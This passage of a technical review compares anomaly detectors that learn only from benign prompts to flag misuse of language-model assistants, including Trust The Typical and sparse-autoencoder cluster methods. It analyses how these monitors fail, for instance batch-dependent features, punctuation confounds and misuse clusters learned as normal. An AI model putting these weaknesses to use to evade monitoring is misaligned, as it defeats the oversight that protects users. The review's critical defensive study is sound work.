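Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues tested the multi-centre method on the changing brightness of stars and other objects in the sky. They sorted the objects into 14 types within three broad classes and trained a separate detector for each broad class, leaving out one type at a time and treating it as the anomaly. Averaged over the 14 types, AUROC was 0.76 for the multi-centre method, 0.65 for Deep SVDD and 0.72 for an autoencoder. The multi-centre method beat Deep SVDD on 11 types, but on blazars it was close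 to chance at 0.51, while the autoencoder reached 0.76. Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that the method works poorly for groups whose members vary a lot, and the members of an assistant's benign groups may well vary a lot too.

This score also ignores how widely each group spreads. Suppose translation requests lie within 1 of a centre at 0, and coding requests lie within 4 of a centre at 10. A request at 3 is far outside the translation group and a request at 7 is inside the coding group, but both score 9.

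A method from September 2026 learns a radius for each group as well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*. It builds on their group's earlier method with two spheres around one centre, but needs no labelled anomalies. For each group $k$, they define a boundary score

$$s_k(x) = \|\phi(x) - c_k\|^2 - R_k^2$$

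which is negative inside the sphere. The anomaly score is the lowest of these, $\min_k s_k(x)$, and the monitor flags a request if it is zero or more. In the example, the request at 3 now scores 8 and the request at 7 scores −7.

Training adds up three terms for each group, along with weight decay:

$$R_k^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n_k^+}\sum_{y_i = k} \max(0,\, s_k(x_i)) + \frac{1}{\mu n_k^-}\sum_{y_i \ne k} \max(0,\, -s_k(x_i))$$

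Here $n_k^+$ and $n_k^-$ are the numbers of examples in group $k$ and in all the other groups. The first term keeps the sphere small, the second penalises members of the group that lie outside it, and the third penalises members of other groups that lie inside it. The third term encourages the network to preserve differences between groups, which Deep SVDD's loss does not do. It works poorly for requests that belong to two groups, such as a request to translate the comments in a program.

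Yang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of small images, each with ten classes. They treated either two or three classes as normal and the rest as anomalies, and tried five combinations of normal classes per dataset in each setting. The method had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The table gives averages over the 15 comparisons in each setting.

| Method | How it forms regions | Two normal classes | Three normal classes |
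|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | One sphere | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Deep Multi-sphere SVDD | Discovers groups | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Multi-class kernel SVDD | Labelled groups, fixed features | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| DeepMAD | Labelled groups, no learned radii | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | Labelled groups, learned radii | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Going from two normal classes to three hurt the single sphere more than it hurt Deep Multi-sphere SVDD. Labels alone did not help, since the kernel method that used them did no better than the single sphere.

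The new method's large lead comes partly from how Yang and colleagues calculated AUROC. They computed it for each normal class against "the rest" and averaged the results. If "the rest" includes the other normal classes, a method scores higher by telling normal classes apart, which the third term trains the network to do. A misuse monitor doesn't need to tell coding from translation if both are allowed.

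Yang and colleagues trained the method on four groups of artificial points in two dimensions and tested it on an unseen, arc-shaped group that came close to one of them. A linear network kept the arc apart from the normal groups. A deeper network shrank the average radius from 0.64 to 0.29 and classified 97% of the normal points correctly, but its AUROC on the anomalies was only 0.58 because it mapped the unseen points towards the normal spheres. A provider that chose between the networks by how neatly they separated benign groups would therefore have picked the worse detector.

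*Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) also puts a spherical boundary around each labelled class. All these methods that use labels depend on the provider's categories. If "programming" covers both web design and malware analysis, one sphere has to contain both.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture replaces each hard-edged sphere with a cloud that is densest at its centre and can stretch by different amounts in different directions. The density at a point is

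$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of benign use in component $k$, $\mu_k$ is its mean and $\Sigma_k$ is its covariance, which records the spread in every direction. The usual fitting procedure starts from a guess and repeats two steps. It first estimates how likely each example is to have come from each component, and then recomputes every share, mean and covariance using those probabilities as weights. It needs no labels.

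The anomaly score is $-\log p(x)$, and the monitor flags requests that score above a threshold. All components contribute to the score, so a request need not belong to just one.

Suppose 90% of requests lie around 0 and 10% around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the scores from this mixture with those from a single Gaussian fitted to the same data.

| Request at | Score, one Gaussian | Score, mixture |
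|---|---|---|
| 0, centre of the common mode | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2, edge of the common mode | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 5, the gap | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| 10, centre of the rare mode | 6.1 | 3.2 |

The single Gaussian scores the empty gap as more normal than the rare mode, and the mixture corrects this. But even in the mixture, the most typical request in the rare mode gets a slightly higher anomaly score than a request at the edge of the common mode, because the score depends on both how common the mode is and how closely the request fits it.

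To choose the number of components, providers can use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = q\log N - 2\log \hat{L}$$

where $q$ is the number of fitted parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the benign data under the best fit. The provider fits mixtures of several sizes and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. In the example, a second component adds three parameters. With 1,000 requests it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 10.4 to be worthwhile, and it raises it by about 830. BIC rewards a good description of benign use, which may not be the description that best separates it from misuse.

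Mixtures are hard to fit directly to text embeddings. A full covariance matrix for a 1,024-dimensional embedding has about 525,000 distinct entries, far more than the number of benign examples in most studies. As a comparison for *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues tested a mixture of eight components with one shared covariance. It performed almost the same as a single Gaussian scored by Mahalanobis distance. The mixture's AUROC was 0.728 on OffensEval and 0.416 on HarmBench, against 0.726 and 0.415 for the single Gaussian. On AdvBench both scored about 0.27, so they usually ranked its harmful commands as more normal than benign prompts. The eight centres made no practical difference, perhaps because the shared covariance was so wide that the distances between centres hardly affected the scores.

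Some detectors also fit Gaussians to known malicious datasets, which makes them dependent on labelled harm.

### Several centres for each text

Unlike the methods described so far, which give each text one position, Context Vector Data Description (CVDD) gives each text several, each capturing a different aspect of it. Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019) introduced CVDD in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*, a year after Ruff's work on Deep SVDD.

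CVDD starts from a fixed word embedding, which turns the words of a text into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_\ell$. A small network with $r$ attention heads then computes $r$ weighted averages of those vectors:

$$m_k = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} a_{kt}\, h_t$$

The weights $a_{kt}$ of head $k$ are positive and add up to 1. One head might concentrate on words of praise and another on names. Each head has its own centre $c_k$, called a context vector, and CVDD measures the distance by the angle between the two:

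$$d(c_k, m_k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(c_k, m_k)\right)$$

The context vectors start at the cluster centres found by k-means. Training then adjusts the attention weights and context vectors to make the distances small on benign text. A penalty pushes the context vectors towards right angles to one another, so they don't all represent the same theme. Every context counts equally for every text early in training, but the provider can later give more weight to the contexts nearest to each text.

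The anomaly score is the average distance over all contexts, so a normal text has to be reasonably close to every one. If a text has distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, its score is 0.4, whereas a multi-sphere method would use the smallest distance, 0.1. Averaging suits film reviews, most of which mention both the plot and the reviewer's opinion. It seems less suitable for an assistant, where an ordinary coding request may have nothing in common with the context that describes translations.

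CVDD is less prone to collapse than Deep SVDD because its word vectors are fixed. Ruff and colleagues found that total collapse is possible only if some word appears in the same place in every training text. A provider could accidentally make total collapse possible by including the same opening instructions in every example.

The contexts are easy to inspect through their most heavily weighted words. In a model trained on 25,000 film reviews, these were "great", "excellent" and "good" in one context, and "plot", "characters" and "story" in another. The review with the highest anomaly score repeated one phrase many times.

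CVDD detected anomalies no better than a single region did. Ruff and colleagues treated one topic at a time as normal and compared CVDD with a one-class SVM on averaged word vectors. Over seven topics from the Reuters news collection, CVDD with ten contexts had an average AUROC of 0.934, and the SVM had 0.933. Over six topics from the 20 Newsgroups forums, CVDD averaged 0.655 with three contexts and 0.628 with ten, and the SVM averaged 0.714. The SVM figures use its best setting for each topic, which slightly favours it. Using only the best context raised CVDD's average to 0.969 on Reuters and 0.772 on 20 Newsgroups, but choosing that context required labelled anomalies.

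Other methods turn the whole text into one embedding and apply a general detector. The benchmark *Text-ADBench* (2025) includes CVDD alongside 330 combinations of ten detectors and 33 embeddings.

### A ball around every benign example

Nearest-neighbour methods divide benign use most finely. They store the benign examples and compare each new request with those closest to it. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest benign example. The provider doesn't have to choose the number or shape of the modes.

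Another version gives each benign example a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest benign neighbour and accepts requests inside any ball. The balls are small where examples are dense, as in a tight group of translation requests, and larger where they are sparse. This solves the problem of a single kernel width but creates a problem for rare uses. If $k$ is 5 and the data contain only three requests about medieval charters, the fifth neighbour of each lies in another mode. Each ball then stretches across the gap between the modes, and the monitor accepts any request that falls inside it.

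Plain neighbour distance did poorly in Ganguly and colleagues' tests. Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.84 on six collections of toxic text, but 0.56 on HarmBench and below chance on AdvBench (0.42) and BeaverTails (0.22).

### How Trust The Typical works

Ganguly and colleagues' own monitor, Trust The Typical (T3), also starts from neighbours. It embeds every prompt with three text encoders. For each encoder, it takes a reference set of $m$ benign prompts and a batch of $n$ new prompts, and draws two kinds of ball. A reference ball reaches from a benign prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the references. A new prompt's own ball reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. Four features follow from these balls:

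| Feature | Value for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if at least one reference ball contains the prompt, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by $km$ |
| Recall | Share of the references that lie inside the prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if the prompt's own ball contains at least one reference, otherwise 0 |

"Precision" and "recall" do not have their usual meanings here. Three encoders with four features each give 12 numbers per prompt.

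To learn which values are normal, T3 splits the benign data in half, using one half as references and treating the other as new prompts. It then fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel to the resulting lists of 12 numbers. For the mixture, it uses BIC to choose the number of components, from 1 to 64. These components describe typical relationships to neighbours, not topics such as coding or translation.

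Ganguly and colleagues also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids that followed the local spread of the data. In so many dimensions the ellipsoids became extremely elongated, and performance fell towards chance.

Recall and coverage depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose the references are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, $k$ is 1, and someone sends a harmful prompt at 5. No reference ball contains it, so its precision and density are 0. If the other prompt in the batch is a similar attack at 5.1, the harmful prompt's own ball has a radius of 0.1 and contains no references, so recall and coverage are 0. If the other prompt is an ordinary one at 1.5, the radius is 3.5 and the ball contains the references at 2 and 3. Recall rises to 0.5 and coverage to 1, so the same harmful prompt looks much more normal.

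### Results on easy and hard misuse

Ganguly and colleagues describe T3's training prompts as free of harmful content. But an appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, in addition to the three collections of ordinary instructions. They also note that the "safe" examples in hh-rlhf contain a lot of toxic text, so the training data probably included some harmful content.

The table gives results on seven collections. The ranges cover the mixture and one-class SVM versions.

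| Misuse collection | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, one-class SVM | Reported FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.0–2.5% |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8–17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 45.4–53.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 58.5–67.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 59.0–68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78.5–87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4–87.6% |

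The last column appears to be mislabelled, because the reported FPRs in two other tests don't match a whole number of safe prompts. In a smaller test with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, the reported 4.35% would be 10.9 safe prompts or 2 jailbreaks. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the reported 22.17% would be 332.5 safe prompts or 133 toxic ones. The figures are therefore probably the share of misuse that T3 misses when it flags 5% of benign prompts. On that reading, the one-class SVM version catches 98% of OffensEval, 83% of AdvBench and 41.5% of HarmBench at a 5% false positive rate.

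T3 clearly beat the guard models on offensive posts. On OffensEval, DuoGuard had an AUROC of 0.827. But on HarmBench, LlamaGuard 3, WildGuard and PolyGuard scored between 0.86 and 0.89, higher than either version of T3. DuoGuard also scored well above T3 on XSTest, at 0.842. Comparing error rates is unfair to guard models that only answer "safe" or "unsafe", because they have only one useful threshold. If it doesn't meet the 95% requirement, their error rate is automatically 100%.

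Much of T3's success comes from the two features that depend on the batch. The reported error rate on four collections was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four features, but between 21% and 35% with only precision and density. A benchmark supplies many similar harmful prompts at once, so each has close neighbours in the batch and a small ball. This could explain why T3 does well on AdvBench, where plain neighbour distance was worse than chance. On a real service, one harmful prompt might arrive among thousands of unrelated requests, and its ball would be much larger.

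The same concern applies to the test with 46 jailbreaks from HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 trained on 1,250 prompts from Dolly and reached an AUROC of 0.98, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that it can catch misuse that imitates benign use. But the jailbreaks all came from one method and probably resembled one another, while the benign prompts came from a different source.

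T3 also had an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about code and human resources, and about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. In the code and human resources tests, the benign prompts came from the general collections, so T3 may have separated the prompts partly by topic. If so, it would also flag legitimate requests about the same subjects.

When Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 with a larger embedding model of 4 billion parameters, the one-class SVM version had an error rate of 41% on OffensEval, compared with 2.0% in the main test. This result contradicts their description of T3 as robust to the choice of encoder.

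T3 failed completely when the benign and harmful examples were nearly the same. One test used the preferred replies in hh-rlhf as benign data and the rejected replies as misuse. Paired replies sometimes differed by a single word, and every method tested, including T3, scored about 0.5.

T3 needs relatively little data and computing time. Its AUROC reached about 0.9 with 1,000 benign prompts. The team also built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, to check replies as the model generated them. Checking every 20 words or so in batches of 32 added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. These tests measured only speed, so they don't show how well T3 detects misuse in batches that small.

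### What the theorems prove

Ganguly and colleagues prove that if new prompts come from the same distribution as the references, expected recall is $k/n$ and expected density is $1/m$. They also prove that expected precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows.

The recall formula depends on batch size. If T3 learns normal values from 20,000 benign prompts and then scores batches of 32, the expected recall of an ordinary prompt is 625 times as high as in training. A provider would have to use the same batch size in both stages or correct for the difference.

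The other theorems cover cases where misuse and benign use have different distributions. If a share $\alpha$ of misuse falls where benign use never occurs, average precision approaches $1 - \alpha$ instead of 1. If misuse occurs in the same places as benign use but in different proportions, average coverage is lower than for benign prompts. In both cases, the difference can be detected with enough data.

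These results assume that prompts are independent draws from fixed distributions, that the numbers of references and new prompts both grow without limit, and that benign use fills a bounded region and is never extremely rare anywhere inside it. An assistant's traffic breaks most of these assumptions, since attackers copy one another, benign use changes, and many legitimate tasks are rare. The theorems also assume that misuse differs from benign use, and prove only that the averages will reflect that difference.

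A difference in averages may be of little use for judging a single prompt. Let $r$ be the density of benign use at a prompt's position divided by the density of misuse there, and suppose there are as many references as new prompts. With $k = 1$, the theorem gives an average coverage of $1 - e^{-1} = 0.63$ for benign prompts. If $r$ is 0.5 for half of the misuse and 1.5 for the other half, average coverage for misuse is

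$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-0.5} + e^{-1.5}\right) = 0.59$$

With 10,000 prompts of each kind, this difference would be easy to detect. But each prompt's coverage is either 0 or 1, and a monitor that flagged every prompt with zero coverage would catch 41% of misuse and flag 37% of benign use.

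## One region or several: what the choice costs

Giving each kind of benign use its own region excludes the empty space that a single region would include as normal. But separate regions also reject more legitimate uses missing from the sample, and each is fitted to fewer examples.

### Two groups and the space between them

Suppose two numbers describe each request. Benign coding requests fill a disc of radius 1 around (−5, 0), and benign translation requests fill another disc of radius 1 around (5, 0). The smallest circle around both discs has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 6. Its area is 36π, 18 times the combined area of the discs. In ten dimensions, the enclosing ball has $6^{10}/2$, or about 30 million, times the combined volume of two balls of radius 1.

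If the anomaly score is the distance from the nearest centre, the two monitors treat three requests as follows.

| Request | One circle (flags above 6) | Two discs (flags above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding at (−5, 0) | 5, accepted | 0, accepted |
| Misuse at (0, 0) | 0, accepted | 5, flagged |
| New legitimate use at (0, 4) | 4, accepted | 6.4, flagged |

The misuse gets the most normal score the circle can give. Every benign example is at least 4 from the centre, so no threshold can flag the misuse without also flagging all of them. The two discs catch the misuse, but they also flag the new group at (0, 4), perhaps customers who have started asking for tax advice, and score it as more anomalous than the misuse. The circle accepts the new group only because of where it happens to fall, and would accept misuse there too.

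The volume ratios overstate the danger if misuse tends to lie near benign use instead of spreading evenly through the space. The same trade-off arises without fitting the regions separately, because a single SVDD sphere with a narrow enough Gaussian kernel also splits in two.

Changing the shape of a single region fixes only part of the problem. The examples here have a variance of 25.25 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, so Mahalanobis distance replaces the circle with a long, flat ellipse. The smallest ellipse of that shape around both discs has about 6 times their combined area, compared with 18 times for the circle. It flags the request at (0, 4) but still gives a score of 0 to (0, 0), which is its centre.

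Deep SVDD's learned sphere can have the same kind of hole, as noted earlier. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* traces this to the loss, which rewards benign examples for being close to the centre but not for filling the sphere evenly. The paper's proposed remedy is to train the network so that normal data follow a chosen shape. In most of its tests the best shape was the surface of a sphere of radius $r$, with the anomaly score

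$$s(x) = \big|\,\|f(x)\| - r\,\big|$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output. The centre of the sphere then gets a high score instead of the lowest one. This works only if the network really does spread benign use over the whole surface, because any bare patch would still count as normal.

### What each extra region costs

Dividing 10,000 benign examples among 50 clusters leaves an average of 200 in each. If 100 numbers describe each request, a cluster's covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, and 200 examples are too few to estimate them well.

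The resulting boundary fits its training examples much better than it fits new requests. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 99.5 for the 200 training examples but about 204 for new requests of the same kind. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores would flag more than 99% of those new requests. With all 10,000 examples in one cluster, the two averages are about 100 and 101.

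A provider can avoid the worst of this by setting the threshold on benign examples held out from fitting. It can also simplify the covariance, for instance by keeping only each number's variance, which leaves 100 entries, or by using one covariance for all clusters. Both simplifications lose some of the local detail that separate regions were meant to capture.

The number of clusters is also uncertain. The survey *Outlier Detection using AI* (2021) stresses that cluster-based detection depends on describing the clusters of normal data properly. Some density-based methods don't need the number in advance, but k-means returns as many clusters as the provider requests, whether or not benign use divides that way. Without labelled examples of misuse, the provider can't check which number of clusters would detect the most misuse.

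Extra regions can also form around misuse that the provider failed to remove from its training data. Suppose each disc holds 4,950 examples and there are another 100 examples of undetected misuse at (0, 0). If the provider runs k-means with three clusters, placing the third centre on the misuse reduces the total squared distance by about 2,500, compared with only about 900 for splitting one of the discs. The best fit therefore gives the misuse its own region, and later copies of it score 0. Automated campaigns that send many similar requests could easily produce such a group.

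One response is to discard small clusters. *Outlier Detection using AI* describes a method that prunes a cluster as an outlier if its weight is below a set threshold. But a threshold high enough to remove a cluster of 100 phishing requests would also remove a cluster of 30 requests to translate medieval charters.

### A comparison on six language models

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* compares these choices most fully on language-model data. Chen and colleagues tested six models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 to a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. For each model, they drew about 206,000 safe examples from collections of maths, coding, exam questions and general instructions, and from the safe parts of three safety benchmarks. They fitted each detector on 80% of these and kept the rest for testing.

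They averaged detection results across three kinds of harm: requests for harmful content from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and eight types of attack from HarmBench. The safe examples include each model's correct refusals of HarmBench attacks, so a detector can't do well on that benchmark simply by recognising refusals.

Both of the paper's own methods use a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and divide the benign examples into clusters with k-means. The frequency-mask method, whose score appeared in the first section, uses the same set of frequently active features for every cluster. The set contains between 25 and 400 features, depending on the model.

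The learned-mask method chooses features separately for each cluster $c$. Training looks for a mask $m_c$, a list of zeros and ones, that keeps as few features as possible while still allowing the decoder to rebuild the cluster's activations. On four of the models, a second stage makes small adjustments to the encoder and decoder for each cluster. If $a(x)$ is the activation, and $E_c$ and $D_c$ are the cluster's encoder and decoder, the anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

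$$s(x) = \|a(x) - D_c\left(m_c \odot E_c(a(x))\right)\|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask sets the unselected features to zero. The table gives averages over the five larger models, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters.

| Method | Regions | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | One sphere | 0.491 | 6% |
| Several learned centres, adapted from CVDD | 50 or 500 centres | 0.692 | 38% |
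| One-class SVM | One boundary in kernel space | 0.858 | 44% |
| Mahalanobis distance | One Gaussian | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 10 or 100 components | 0.903 | 61% |
| Frequency mask | 50 or 100 clusters | 0.904 | 47% |
| Learned mask | 50 or 100 clusters | 0.909 | 62% |
| Probe trained on labelled harm | None | 0.986 | 94% |

The number of regions accounts for little of the variation in AUROC. A single Gaussian scored within 0.016 of the best benign-only method and far above the method with up to 500 learned centres. Deep SVDD also has one region, but it scored close to chance, and on Llama 3 its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.18 across runs. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, no benign-only method reached an AUROC of 0.80.

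The single Gaussian scales distance by the benign spread in each direction, whereas both weak methods use plain distance in a network's learned space. *SSD* (2021), a study of image data, helps explain why scaling matters. It measured how well each principal direction separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and found that the directions with the most variation separated them worst. Plain distance gives those directions the most weight, and scaling removes that bias.

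Several regions look more useful at a strict threshold. The mixture caught 61% of misuse at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 48% for the single Gaussian. On GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 73% and 42%. But the mixture did slightly worse than the Gaussian on Llama 3 and Gemma, and the frequency mask, which has 50 or 100 clusters, caught no more than the Gaussian on average. The mixture and the Gaussian also differ in more than the number of regions, because the mixture models only the variance of each number while the Gaussian has a full covariance matrix.

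All the benign-only results are probably optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires harmful examples. The benign test examples also came from the same collections as the training examples. The frequency mask did much worse on benign collections that were not in its training data, as the next section explains.

### What changed the results most

Chen and colleagues varied the parts of their methods to see which mattered. Replacing the learned network in the several-centres method with the sparse autoencoder raised the method's average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. The choice of layer had an effect of similar size. On Llama 3, with HarmBench as the only misuse data, the frequency mask's AUROC ranged from 0.785 to 0.956 depending on the layer. The layer they had chosen for Llama 3 was the best one, but on Gemma their chosen layer gave 0.828 and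 an earlier layer gave 0.963.

On Gemma, changing the sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty and training length moved the average AUROC between 0.627 and 0.856. That range is much wider than the 0.010 difference between one Gaussian and a mixture.

A mask that drops rarely active features raised AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Chen and colleagues chose the best number of clusters for the version without a mask, which favored that version in the comparison.

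Giving each cluster its own frequency mask lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. This fits poorly with the paper's argument that the important structure is local, but the learned masks also differ between clusters, and they did well. The average may have dropped because scores computed from different features are hard to compare.

The best number of clusters varied from model to model. The table shows the frequency mask's AUROC for four of the six numbers tested.

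| Model | 10 clusters | 50 clusters | 100 clusters | 500 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.879 | 0.914 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.884 | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.880 | 0.848 | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.927 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.832 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.801 | 0.783 |

On Ministral, going from 50 clusters to 100 lowered the score by 0.146, because the method became much worse at detecting HarmBench attacks. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this. A provider without labelled examples of misuse would have had no warning of the drop. They also didn't test a single cluster scored in the same way, which would have isolated the benefit of having several.

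Dividing the data leaves fewer examples for estimating each cluster's covariance. On Llama 3, Mahalanobis distance, computed with a separate covariance for each cluster, reached a best AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.937 for the method's usual sum of differences from the cluster's centre. On Qwen3, it reached 0.770, compared with 0.915. The covariances usually worked only with a large constant added to their diagonals, which suggests that the clusters had too few examples to estimate them reliably. With 100 clusters, each would hold about 1,650 training examples on average, while a covariance of 400 features has 80,200 distinct entries. On Gemma, however, Mahalanobis distance gave the best result in this test.

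A single threshold also produces very different false alarm rates across clusters. On Llama 3, the threshold that flagged 5% of benign examples overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten benign test examples, and more than half in seven others. If the clusters matched kinds of customer, a few groups would get nearly all the false alarms.

Misuse was even more concentrated, with half of it in just two to nine clusters on every model. One Llama 3 cluster contained 60,372 harmful examples and only 510 safe ones. A request's cluster would therefore have been strong evidence of whether it was misuse, but a method trained only on benign data can't identify the clusters where misuse is common.

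Safe and harmful examples in the same cluster mostly activated the same features among those the mask kept, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model. The detector therefore responded mainly to how strongly the features were active and less to which ones were active, which helps explain why the methods work.

The benign data also varied in few directions. On Llama 3, a typical cluster needed 22 directions to account for 90% of the variation among its most frequent features, and all the benign data together needed only 72 out of 16,384. Chen and colleagues present the figure of 22 as support for local methods. But a single Gaussian may have done nearly as well because even the undivided data varied in far fewer directions than the number of features suggests.

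### What the theorem leaves unproved

The paper's theorem is about the frequency-mask method. It compares the detector fitted to $n$ benign examples with the ideal version that unlimited benign data would produce. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the two disagree on at most a share $\eta + L\varepsilon$ of benign requests, where

$$\varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{\frac{2s}{n\pi}}\left(v + B\sqrt{2\log\frac{4K}{\delta}}\right)$$

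Here $K$ is the number of clusters, $\pi$ is the share of benign use in the smallest cluster, and $s$ is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster. The constants $v$ and $B$ limit the spread inside clusters, and $L$ limits how many benign requests score close to the threshold. The share of benign requests that go to the wrong cluster is $\eta$, and the resulting error in the cluster centres is $\rho$.

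Small clusters are a problem because they increase the square-root term in the formula. With 165,000 examples split into 50 equal clusters, each cluster has 3,300. If the smallest had only 132, the term would be five times as large. The total number of features matters much less, because it appears only inside a logarithm in one of the theorem's conditions.

The theorem does not prove that the detector catches misuse. The ideal version of the detector is the same method with more benign data, and even that version fails if misuse lies close to the cluster centres. Chen and colleagues say that whether the detector catches misuse depends on the harmful data and can't be determined from local sparsity alone.

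The result also still contains the clustering errors $\eta$ and $\rho$. The theorem doesn't show that they become small as the data grow, and k-means can settle on a poor solution. The proof also assumes that the sparse autoencoder was fixed in advance or trained on separate data, but the experiments trained it on the same pool of safe examples as the detector.

The theorem guarantees that the method selects the right features only if there is a clear gap in frequency between the last feature it keeps and the first one it drops. The Llama 3 detector probably doesn't meet this condition. With 165,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the gap must be at least 2.6 percentage points. The detector keeps 400 features, and because frequencies can't exceed 100%, the average gap between one kept feature and the next is at most 0.25 points. The method may still work well, but the theorem probably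 doesn't explain why.

Chen and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which the choice of features matters most. It has one cluster, one feature that perfectly separates safe from harmful inputs, and a growing number of weak features that switch on at random. AUROC is 1 with the mask but approaches 0.5 without it, because the random features outweigh the useful one. The mask keeps the useful feature because it is always active in benign data, and would discard it if it were rarely active.

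### One reference direction against several

A much smaller study appears to favour the simplest possible description of benign use. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, introduced LatentBiopsy, which learns from 200 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. It finds the direction $c$ in which their activations vary most and measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activation $f(x)$ at the last token:

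$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{f(x) \cdot c}{\|f(x)\|}\right)$$

It then fits a normal distribution to the benign angles and flags prompts whose angle is unusually large or small. For comparison, Llorente-Saguer also measured angles to the two, three or four directions of greatest variation and fitted a Gaussian mixture to those angles.

One direction worked better than several in all six models tested. It separated AdvBench's harmful commands from other Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964, and the best version with more directions scored 0.033 to 0.063 lower. Because a direction is a measurement rather than a region, this result doesn't show that benign use forms a single group.

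The experiments used only versions of two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. The 200 training prompts came from one collection, so they vary far less than the prompts a real service would receive. Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector without harmful data, but chose the layer where one direction had the highest AUROC on the harmful test prompts. This choice probably had a limited effect on the comparison, because one direction also did better at every other layer.

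Despite the high AUROC, detection can be poor at strict thresholds. On the base version of the larger model, benign angles averaged 1.16 radians with a standard deviation of 0.27. Harmful prompts averaged 1.81 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so nearly all of them lay about 2.4 benign standard deviations from the benign mean. If the angles follow normal distributions, a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts catches almost all harmful ones, but a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts catches only about 7% of harmful ones.

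The tight grouping of the harmful prompts also suggests that the detector was reacting to their form. Llorente-Saguer first suspected AdvBench's repetitive wording. A month later, Llorente-Saguer's follow-up, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), reported a simpler explanation, which is that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. Checking the final punctuation mark alone separates the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. LatentBiopsy reads the activation at the last token, which in AdvBench would normally be that full stop.

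The follow-up removed the final punctuation and tested 12 models from four families. Directions learned only from benign prompts had an AUROC below 0.78 on every model and caught less than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. A random direction did about as well on some models, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74. The benign-only directions scored this low even with some help from Llorente-Saguer, who reversed any score that ranked harmful prompts as more normal than benign ones.

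The follow-up combined activations from all the tokens in a prompt, where the first study read only the last one, and it added harder prompts of both kinds, so punctuation may not account for the whole drop. It also learned a direction from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. That direction had an average AUROC of 0.975 on the same test, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect harm. But the direction in which benign prompts varied most gave little indication of where to find that information, since the two directions were an average of 82 degrees apart.

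## When new legitimate use is flagged as misuse

A benign shift is a change in legitimate use that the training examples did not cover, such as a new profession or language. Suppose clinics in Tanzania sign up for the general assistant, and midwives start asking in Swahili about doses and complications. If the benign examples contain no Swahili and little medicine, these questions lie far from all of them, as does the request for ransomware. The anomaly score measures only that distance, and nothing in the training data indicates which is harmful.

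### Why the score can't separate them

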